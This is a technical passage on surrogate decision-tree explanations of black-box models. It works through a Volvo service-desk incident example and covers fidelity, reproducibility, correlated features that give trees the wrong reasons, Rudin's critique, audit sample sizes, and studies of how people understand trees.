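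The main results are ranks, and a method can rank first even if its predictions differ greatly from the forest's. *When stakes are high* (2020) gives absolute figures for six insurance data sets. Its surrogate, a generalised linear model, had an average R² of 0.90 against a gradient boosting model and beat a decision tree surrogate on at least five of the six. It is also unclear how hard the forests in the 2026 comparison were to imitate. Mairhöfer and colleagues give a minimum node size of 10% of the training cases, which should keep the trees fairly small, but they also call the trees unconstrained and report up to 671 splits in a single tree.

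None of the 12 methods clusters the cases first, so the comparison doesn't test the Volvo method. It does show how well a single small tree can do, which is the standard that cluster trees have to beat. In a simulation of digit displays with irrelevant features added, the tree fitted to the true digits matched the forest best, even though it never used the forest's outputs. So a tree can have high fidelity simply because it and the black box have learned the same obvious patterns from the data.

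Even when fidelity is high, the remaining disagreement between a surrogate and its black box may be important. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical outcomes. Some had high fidelity but lacked the predictive gains that set the network apart from simpler models. Several even predicted the outcomes worse than linear models trained directly on the data. If a company chose a network because it beats a simple model by a few percentage points, a surrogate with 95% fidelity may omit that advantage.

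### What to report

Someone who publishes cluster trees can let readers check most of this with one table and a few baselines. The baselines should use pooled R² on the same held-out cases, because the variation to explain is then the same for every method. A useful report includes:

- the number of fitted and held-out cases in each cluster and the number of leaves in its tree, from which readers can work out the cases per leaf;
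- the typical error in score units and the R² for each cluster on held-out cases or, for classes, the agreement for each class and the share of the most common answer;
- the number of held-out cases in each cluster that the tree and the black box put on different sides of the cut-off;
- the pooled R² of the trees next to that of the cluster means alone, which separates the work of the trees from that of the clustering;
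- the pooled R² of one CART tree with the same total number of leaves, for example 216 leaves for 27 trees with eight each;
- the pooled R² of trees fitted to random groups of the same sizes as the clusters, averaged over several draws, much as Britton used random groups to test VINE's descriptions.

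## Would the same explanation come out a second time?

A manager who reruns the Volvo method may get a different rule for incident 18, even if the network's score for it stays the same. The clusters can change if K-means starts from different centroids or the analyst picks a different K. A few different incidents in the log can change both the clusters and the trees. Retraining the network can change the scores as well as the clusters and trees.

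The first two causes don't change the black box, so a new rule is a different description of the same model. After retraining, a new rule may be correct because the model works differently. To tell the causes apart, an analyst can vary one at a time, first rerunning K-means on the same activations, then redrawing the incidents but keeping the network, and then retraining the network. Unit 14 in a retrained network may not have the same function as unit 14 in the old one, so the analyst has to match old and new clusters by the incidents they contain.

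### Clusters that move

With few clusters, the starting point may hardly matter. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) reports a test of K-means with 1,000 random seeds. With three clusters, every run ended within 1% of the lowest within-cluster sum of squares. With six, only 6% of runs did, or 9% with K-means++, a common way of spreading out the starting centroids. Keeping the best of several runs helps, but at 9% per run, there is still a 15% chance that none of 20 runs will come within 1% of the lowest value. The problem is probably worse with Volvo's 27 clusters. Mehdiyev and Fettke give that number for their latest run, which suggests that earlier runs produced different numbers of clusters.

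K-means produces clusters even when the data contain no groups. In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026), runs on random data from different starting points had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.33 (identical groupings score 1). This disagreement was the main sign that the clusters weren't real. Changing only the number of clusters, K, can also give quite different groups, as *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (2026) illustrates. R-LOCO's success at finding important features also varied with K.

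*Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* describes two checks on how the data affect the clusters. The first tests whether the same groups appear in different subsamples, and the second tests whether cluster labels learned on some cases can predict the labels of held-out ones. In *ERICA*, Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026) applied their own replicability test to three breast cancer gene-expression datasets and found clusterings that did not replicate.

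Even a small shift in the centroids can change an explanation. Suppose that a network has one hidden activation and that two clusters have centroids at 2 and 8. The boundary is at 5, so incidents with activations of 4.9 and 5.1 belong to different clusters. The network treats them almost identically, but the first cluster's tree gives one a rule about impact, and the second cluster's tree gives the other a rule about waiting time. If a new run moves the centroids to 2.3 and 8.1, the boundary moves to 5.2, and the second incident also gets the rule about impact.

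*Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* (Tzionis, Kougka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stability, which concerns reruns on the same case, from robustness, which concerns small changes to the case. *ExplainReduce* measures something close to robustness by applying a case's explanatory model to the case's five nearest neighbours and calculating the error. For an incident near the boundary between two clusters, an analyst could also run both clusters' trees. If their scores differ widely, at least one tree describes the network badly there. If the scores agree but the rules differ, the user can see both rules.

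### How two incidents can change a tree

CART's greedy search makes it unstable even when the clusters stay the same. Suppose that a black box gives incidents with medium impact and a long wait a score of 0.1, and all others 0.9. A cluster contains 100 incidents, and then two more arrive:

| | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium impact, long wait | 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| Medium impact, short wait | 0.9 | 20 | 22 |
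| Other impact, long wait | 0.9 | 21 | 21 |
| Other impact, short wait | 0.9 | 39 | 39 |
| Squared error left by a first split on impact | | 6.40 | 6.70 |
| Squared error left by a first split on the wait | | 6.56 | 6.56 |

Before the two incidents arrive, CART splits on impact, then splits the medium-impact incidents on the wait. Afterwards, it splits on the wait, then splits the long-wait incidents on impact. Both trees match the black box perfectly, but they give different rules for 82 of the 102 incidents. For a high-impact incident with a short wait, the first tree's rule uses only the impact, while the second tree's uses only the wait. If the analyst allows just one split, the predictions change too, and the tree's score for a medium-impact incident with a short wait rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

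In a larger tree, a different first split sends different cases to every node below it, so the changes spread down the tree. *Approximation Trees* points out that the structure varies most near the bottom, the part that explanations of single predictions rely on.

### Asking the black box for more cases

*Approximation Trees*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, generates artificial cases mainly to make each split reproducible. At each node, the method adds a little noise to the real cases that reach it, runs the black box on the results, and finds the best split. It then estimates the chance that a fresh sample of the same size would favour a particular alternative:

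p = Φ(−d√n / (s√2))

Here n is the number of artificial cases, and d is the gap between the two splits on the Gini index, a measure of how mixed the classes remain after a split. The standard error of that gap is s/√n, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 accounts for chance in both samples. The method adds up p over all the alternatives and, if the total exceeds a limit such as 10%, creates more cases and tests again. With a single alternative and 1,000 cases to start with, the formula implies:

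| Chance of a different split at 1,000 cases | Cases needed to reduce it to 10% |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 6,000 |
| 45% | about 104,000 |
| 49% | about 2.6 million |

Halving the gap between two splits quadruples the number of cases needed to choose between them, so a close tie can require very many. The method therefore caps the number of cases and accepts whichever split is ahead when it reaches the cap.

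The main test used random forests of 200 trees as black boxes. For each of eight data sets, the researchers kept the forest fixed and built 100 surrogate trees with up to five levels of splits, allowing up to 500,000 artificial cases per split. For comparison, they built 100 trees that each used one artificial sample, nine times the size of the training data. Two trees counted as the same only if all their features and thresholds matched:

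| Data | Different trees, one sample | Different trees, with the test | Most common tree, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 of 100 |
| Climate model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

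Without the test, every run produced a different tree on five of the eight data sets. The test helped on every data set, but on half of them the most common tree still appeared in less than a third of the runs. Large trees are less likely to recur because every split has to match. If each of 31 splits has a 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree recurs about 20% of the time. With seven splits, as in a full tree of depth three, it recurs about 70% of the time.

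The trees agreed with the forest on roughly 80% of cases or more with or without the test, so making them more reproducible did not make them more faithful. The journal version of *Approximation Trees* reports that fidelity also stayed the same whatever the cap. It includes two simulations that resampled the real cases. In both, adding noise before fitting produced trees that were much more reproducible and matched the black box better than trees from fitting CART directly to the resampled cases.

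A later paper, *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022), compares whole trees instead of single splits. Its method grows 100 candidate trees on different artificial samples, groups those that use the same features in the same places, and enlarges the sample until one group is reliably the best. For trees of depth three and a fixed forest, the share of runs with the most common structure rose from 44% to 100% on mammography data and from 11% to 94% on breast cancer data. *Approximation Trees* reached 80% and 14% in the same comparison. The 14% is far below the 69% in the table, but the cap was five times lower and the artificial cases came from a different procedure. Depth also remains a problem for the newer method, which no longer seemed to add any stability with trees of depth seven on the breast cancer data.

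Both methods keep the black box fixed, so neither deals with retraining. *Approximation Trees* has a partial safeguard for random forests. It stops splitting a node when chance variation in the forest's training data could explain the differences between the forest's scores there. In a simulation where one split was correct, this rule chose exactly one split for 497 of 500 data sets. But the rule doesn't show whether a retrained forest would lead to a different tree.

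### Keeping explanations similar after an update

When a model has to change, its users may still want its explanations to change as little as possible. Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, proposes a measure of how far the rule for a case moves when a new tree replaces an old one. Suzuki presented the work at the KDD conference in August 2026. The measure, BCLTX, treats a rule as a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every feature. One of its two recommended versions is

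δ = (1/2m) Σⱼ [(lⱼ − l′ⱼ)² + (uⱼ − u′ⱼ)²] / σⱼ²

where l′ and u′ are the bounds in the new tree, m is the number of features, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j. If a rule sets no bound, the lowest or highest value in the data takes its place. Suppose that there are ten features and that waiting times start at 0 and have a standard deviation of 100 seconds. If "more than 170 seconds" becomes "more than 270 seconds", δ is 1/20, or 0.05. If the condition disappears, δ is 1.7²/20, or about 0.14. A simpler version counts only the features that enter or leave the rule, so it gives 0 for the first change and 0.1 for the second.

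Suzuki's algorithm, CART-BCTX, adds this measure to CART's choice of splits. It scores each candidate split by how much it reduces the prediction error, plus a weight λ times how much closer it brings the new rules to the old ones. By default, the second part counts only cases that the old tree predicted correctly, which leaves the new tree freer to correct old mistakes.

In the main experiments, on ten data sets, Suzuki trained an old tree on 500 cases and a new one on those cases plus 500 more. With a small λ, the new trees gained about as much accuracy over the old ones as ordinary CART trees did, and their rules changed less. A larger λ kept the rules even closer to the old ones but reduced the gain in accuracy. Suzuki shows this trade-off in plots and doesn't give a single number for it. Computing time roughly doubled at worst. In one spam-detection example, δ was 4.17 for ordinary CART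 and 2.35 for CART-BCTX. Suzuki leaves the question of how much such differences matter in practice to future user studies.

In these experiments, the tree is the model itself. For a surrogate, the same weight could also reduce fidelity. If a retrained black box no longer uses the waiting time but the tree keeps the old condition, the user won't see the change. It would be safer to refit the surrogate without the weight and use δ only to find the cases whose rules changed most.

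### When many trees fit equally well

The easiest way to get the same explanation twice is to fix the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) notes that K-means starts from random centroids, so the random source must be managed correctly. Fixing the seed is good practice when a result must be reproduced exactly, but it only hides the other trees that a different seed would have produced. DLIME's perfect repeatability likewise came from having no random steps.

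A surrogate can also be stable because it is too simple to follow the black box. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports stability scores mostly above 0.95 for three kinds of surrogate, yet the ordinary tree had an R² of only 0.56 on the diabetes data. Stability also depends on how the artificial cases are drawn. Zhou and colleagues got more stable depth-three trees when they drew each feature independently, but they warn that the differences between candidate trees may then come from combinations of feature values that seldom occur.

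Even a large and realistic sample shows only which tree is best, perhaps by a tiny margin. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted the trees of depth three or less that come close to the best one. They scored each tree by its error rate plus 0.01 per leaf and kept those within 0.02 of the best score:

| Data | Near-best trees | Trees with different logic |
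|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon offers | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |

These trees predicted real outcomes, but a surrogate that predicts a black box's classes can have just as many near-best alternatives. Most of the near-best trees use the same logic as another, like the two trees for the 102 incidents above. McTavish and colleagues merge such duplicates by rewriting each tree as a logical formula. In the incident example, a score is high if the impact is not medium or if the wait is short. The explanation for a high-impact incident with a short wait then includes both reasons, instead of only the one CART checked first.

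Thousands of trees with different logic remain, and a user could choose among them. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds nearly all the near-best trees with far less time and memory than earlier methods. Volvo could use it to look for a tree whose conditions a manager can easily check. The algorithm handles only yes-or-no features and two classes, so an analyst would first have to split the waiting times at thresholds and sort the scores into "flagged" and "not flagged".

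The tree's purpose determines what the user needs to be told. *Approximation Trees* points out that a tree that makes the decisions itself can reasonably serve as the explanation for them, even if chance partly determined its structure. But a tree meant to reveal something about a black box has to be reproducible. For incident 18, the analyst could refit the clusters and trees 100 times and add a note to the rule, such as this one with invented figures: "Impact appeared in 62 of 100 refits and waiting time in 55. The score stayed below the cut-off in all of them." The note could also give the range of each threshold and how often the incident was clustered with mostly different incidents. If two rules fit about equally well, the manager should see both before asking staff about a waiting time that appears in only one of them.

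## Can a tree that matches the model still give the wrong reasons?

A tree can match a black box on every available case and still split on a feature that the black box does not use. This can happen when two features carry the same information in the data.

### Two waiting times

When an incident has only two entries in Volvo's log, the time since the start and the time since the previous event are equal. In the sample incident from Volvo IT's guide, both are 74 seconds. Suppose that every incident in a cluster is at its second entry and that the black box uses only the time since the start, x₁. It gives a score of 0.20 if x₁ is above 100 seconds and 0.95 otherwise. A split on the time since the previous event, x₂, leaves exactly the same squared error as a split on x₁, so CART has no basis for choosing between them. Suppose it picks x₂:

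| Incident | x₁ | x₂ | Black box | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, second entry | 50 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B, second entry | 80 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C, second entry | 120 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D, second entry | 150 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E, third entry | 150 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| F, third entry | 400 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| G, third entry | 90 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| H, third entry | 300 | 140 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

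The tree's R² is 1 on the first four incidents but −1.67 on the last four, which is much worse than always predicting the mean. Held-out incidents wouldn't reveal the problem if they were also at their second entry. Refitting the tree might reveal it, but only if the software breaks ties at random. The direct test is to change x₂ alone and rerun the black box. If x₂ falls from 120 to 30 for incident C, the black box's score stays at 0.20.

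*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) quotes a general form of this warning, that models fitted to the same data with similar test results can disagree when they extrapolate. Two features don't have to be identical for a tree to split on the wrong one. If a black box adds up two features, a third feature that it ignores can give a better first split than either of them if it correlates strongly with their sum.

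### Causes, advice and protected traits

The tree doesn't show that slow responses cause push-to-front, though a manager might read it that way. It could support that conclusion only if the network used x₂, which it doesn't, and x₂ affected what staff do. Even a tree that correctly split on x₁ would only describe how the network scores incidents, and would not be evidence that long waits make staff pass incidents on.

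Relying on the tree also leads to bad decisions. A manager who wants higher scores might tell staff to log updates more often, since each update resets x₂. The tree's score for a long-running incident would rise to 0.95, but the network's would stay at 0.20.

Advice based on a tree can fail even when the tree uses the right features. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to change one feature of a case so that a neural network would reverse its output. Some had learned from a surrogate tree and others from the weights of a linear surrogate, and both surrogates matched the network on 90% of the cases shown. On wine-quality data, the tree group succeeded 26.8% of the time and the weights group 43.6%. On mushroom data, the groups did not differ significantly. The tree group made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past the tree's thresholds,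 and the network's boundary often lay elsewhere. LORE's counterfactual rules failed in much the same way.

When the feature is a protected trait such as race, the same confusion can lead to a false accusation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the linear model depended on race as well as on age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A linear model can't fit a curved relationship with age, so it may use race to reduce the error, and COMPAS itself may not use race at all.

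A tree can also leave out a feature that the black box uses. If x₁ were a protected trait and x₂ a postcode that matched it, the tree would mention only the postcode. So if a trait is missing from the tree, that is no evidence that the black box ignores it. Providers can also deliberately make surrogate explanations look innocent, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) starts from this risk.

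Two checks that don't need a surrogate work better. Changing only the trait and rerunning the black box shows whether it uses the trait directly. Comparing outputs and error rates across groups shows whether the groups fare differently, whichever features are responsible.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin goes further, arguing that if people still need a black box, any explanation of it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched everything the black box computes would equal it, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, or the model. Rudin would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions", and wants people to use models they can read directly for high-stakes decisions.

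The first step of Rudin's argument holds for a surrogate of the whole model, but a regional tree can match the black box exactly in its region without making it redundant elsewhere. The 10% disagreement is also less hidden than Rudin suggests, because a user can compare the two outputs for a given case, as Mehdiyev and Fettke do for incident 18. But matching outputs don't show that the reasons match, so the tree that splits on x₂ supports Rudin's position better than the disagreement does.

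Readable models are also often as accurate as black-box models. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms will contain at least one. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed data set differed by at most 1%. The researchers improved performance more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

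Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would require developers to report the accuracy of their readable alternatives.

Readable models are not always available, though. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) notes that they may not be expressive enough for complex tasks. Rudin accepts that they take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations have nobody who can build them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points to legal proceedings, where someone may have to explain a model after the fact, when it is too late to use a better one. The same survey cites a warning that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking.

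Approximations can also serve a limited purpose well. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes how explanations expose models that rely on accidental patterns, such as watermarks in images, which standard accuracy tests miss. Rudin concedes that an interpretable model, or "even an explainable model", would have revealed that a network was reading the word "portable" on X-ray images instead of their medical content. For this purpose, a surrogate only has to raise a suspicion, which an analyst can then test on the black box. A rejected loan applicant who receives a rule as the reason usually can't run that test.

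### Why not use the trees instead?

If the Volvo trees matched the network almost everywhere, Volvo could use them to make the decisions instead. A split on x₂ would then be the real reason for a decision, though perhaps a poor one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise argue that a surrogate that covers all inputs could replace the model.

Trees that closely match the network may still not predict well enough. If two classifiers agree on 98% of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most two percentage points. But 2% of 1,000 incidents is 20, and the network makes only about 41 correct push-to-front flags per 1,000. The trees could lose nearly half of those at worst, or remove 20 of the 102 false flags at best. To find out how well the trees predict, Volvo would have to compare both models with the true outcomes of the same held-out incidents. If the trees did as well as the network,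 there would be little reason to keep the network.

The trees can't replace the network as they stand, because the network is still needed to assign a new incident to its cluster. Volvo would first have to define the regions by the original features and then test the whole system again.

Size is a smaller obstacle. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) points out that people can't work through a whole tree if it is too large. Here, 27 eight-leaf trees contain 216 rules in total. But Rudin notes that a large logical model can still give a short explanation for each decision. Newer tree algorithms may also reduce the number of rules. In *Literati* (2026), each node applies a more flexible test to a single feature, which replaces repeated splits and makes the tree more compact.

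### How many cases an audit needs

A regulator or a group of customers may have to check explanations without access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculate how many cases they would need. In their framework, the explanation for a case consists of a region R around it and a simple classifier g that should match the black box f there. The auditor receives random cases with their outputs and explanations, but can't choose new cases to run. The local loss of an explanation is

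L = the share of cases in R on which g and f disagree

and the auditor wants to estimate how many cases have a local loss above some tolerance γ, such as 10%.

The result depends on λ, the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. For any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method for which, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

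1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases are enough, where ε₁ and ε₂ set the precision. The reason is that an auditor can judge an explanation only from cases that happen to fall in its region, and few cases fall in a small one.

An explanation for a single case can apply to only a tiny region. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation within a ball around the case either differs from the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

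Large shared clusters make the task much easier. Suppose that the auditor wants about 100 cases in every region, enough to estimate a local loss of 10% with a standard error of three percentage points:

| Share of cases in the smallest region | Cases needed on average |
|---|---|
| 1 in 27, as with equal Volvo clusters | 2,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million |

An audit can leave out a few tiny clusters. If they hold 1% of the cases in total, omitting them changes the final estimate by at most one percentage point.

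These savings come with conditions. A small tree is less likely to match the model across a large region. The theorems cover only yes-or-no outputs, so an auditor at Volvo would compare flags instead of scores. The auditor must also know which region each case belongs to, so an outside audit needs regions with readable descriptions instead of clusters of hidden activations.

The tree that splits on x₂ would pass such an audit if x₁ and x₂ were equal in every case the auditor receives, because the local loss would be zero. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a low loss necessary but not sufficient for trust, and conclude that auditors need more access to the model when the data have many features.

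### Do people understand trees?

A faithful tree helps only if people read it correctly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked their participants to predict, from six features, which of two types the network would assign to a wine or a mushroom. Participants would be right 50% of the time by guessing and 90% of the time by following the tree perfectly. When they could see a tree of depth two or three, they were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. When they had to remember the tree, both figures fell to 63.9%.

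People who had learned from linear weights showed no significant drop, and on wines they did better from memory than the tree group, at 72.3%. On mushrooms, with the explanation in view, people using trees scored 78.7% and people using weights scored 65.6%. Tree depth made no significant difference. Unlike the test of MUSE, this one used the black box's outputs as the correct answers. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 recruits after a comprehension check, so the results describe people who could already understand the explanations.

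Larger trees do cause more errors in some settings. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, showed 49 people written explanations of trees that predict heart disease. They then asked which features the tree had used, and how well people thought they understood it:

| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Features marked wrongly | Self-rated understanding, 0 to 1 |
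|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own path | 6 | 7% | 0.71 |
| The patient's own path | 9 | 13% | 0.67 |
| All rules for high risk | 6 | 19% | 0.72 |
| All rules for high risk | 10 | 30% | 0.74 |

Errors rose significantly with the larger trees, but people's ratings of their own understanding didn't change significantly. The explanations of the larger trees also contained confusing "even if" clauses, so the trees differed in more than size. The results still support showing a manager only the path for one incident, as the Volvo method does. *EUCA* (2021) suggests something similar, after some participants failed to understand even a tree with two features and two levels.

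The best format also depends on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an AI agent's decisions better from trees than from text, but those with little computing experience did better with text. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car that gave wrong advice about 30% of the time. They preferred explanations in sentences to trees and maps of important features, and made fewer mistakes with the sentences. A written rule is probably better than a diagram for service desk staff.

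How faithful an explanation has to be for people to benefit is less clear. The most direct test used highlighted stretches of a curve instead of trees. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions, and varied how much of the highlighting covered the part that determined the decision:

| Correctness of the highlighting | Correct predictions |
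|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the first two rows was inconclusive, but at 70% correctness people did barely better than chance. Some participants had the same problem as the tree that splits on x₂. They predicted well but named the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation lacked the information participants wanted, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. For example, they treated the shape of an ICE curve as evidence of how important a feature was. Giving them more explanations didn't reliably correct this. In an online test with 316 people, users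 got better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a chatbot first told them what an explanation couldn't support and then offered a suitable one. A rule from a cluster tree could come with a similar warning that the rule summarises the network's scores for similar incidents and is not advice on what to change.

Such warnings matter because, according to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), rule-based explanations often make people rely more on a model's predictions, even wrong ones. About 71% of the Volvo network's flags are false, so a convincing rule could do a manager more harm than good.

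### Pixels, words and time points

Thresholds work for features that mean something on their own, such as a waiting time or an impact level. A single pixel doesn't, so a reader would learn nothing from a rule such as "pixel 312 is brighter than 0.4". Words are easier to read, but their effect depends on the words around them, as when "good" is praise in one film review and part of "not good" in another.

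In Baer and colleagues' time-series study, each curve has 200 points, and its class depends on whether a 30-point stretch at a random position contains a peak or a valley. Any given point falls inside that stretch in fewer than one curve in five, so a split on its value separates the classes poorly. If the tree were instead given the average height of the stretch relative to its surroundings, one split could separate most of the curves.

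Trees therefore need readable features, and Rudin's claim about accuracy depends on them too. For images, the features could be segments, as in LIMEtree, or concepts such as "has a beak". Teso and colleagues review explanations based on concepts. An analyst could cluster an image network's hidden activations and fit the trees to the concepts. But people or another model would have to label the concepts in every image, and labeling mistakes would affect the rules. A tree might also split on "has a beak" because beaks and feathers appear together in the photographs, even if the network responds only to feathers.
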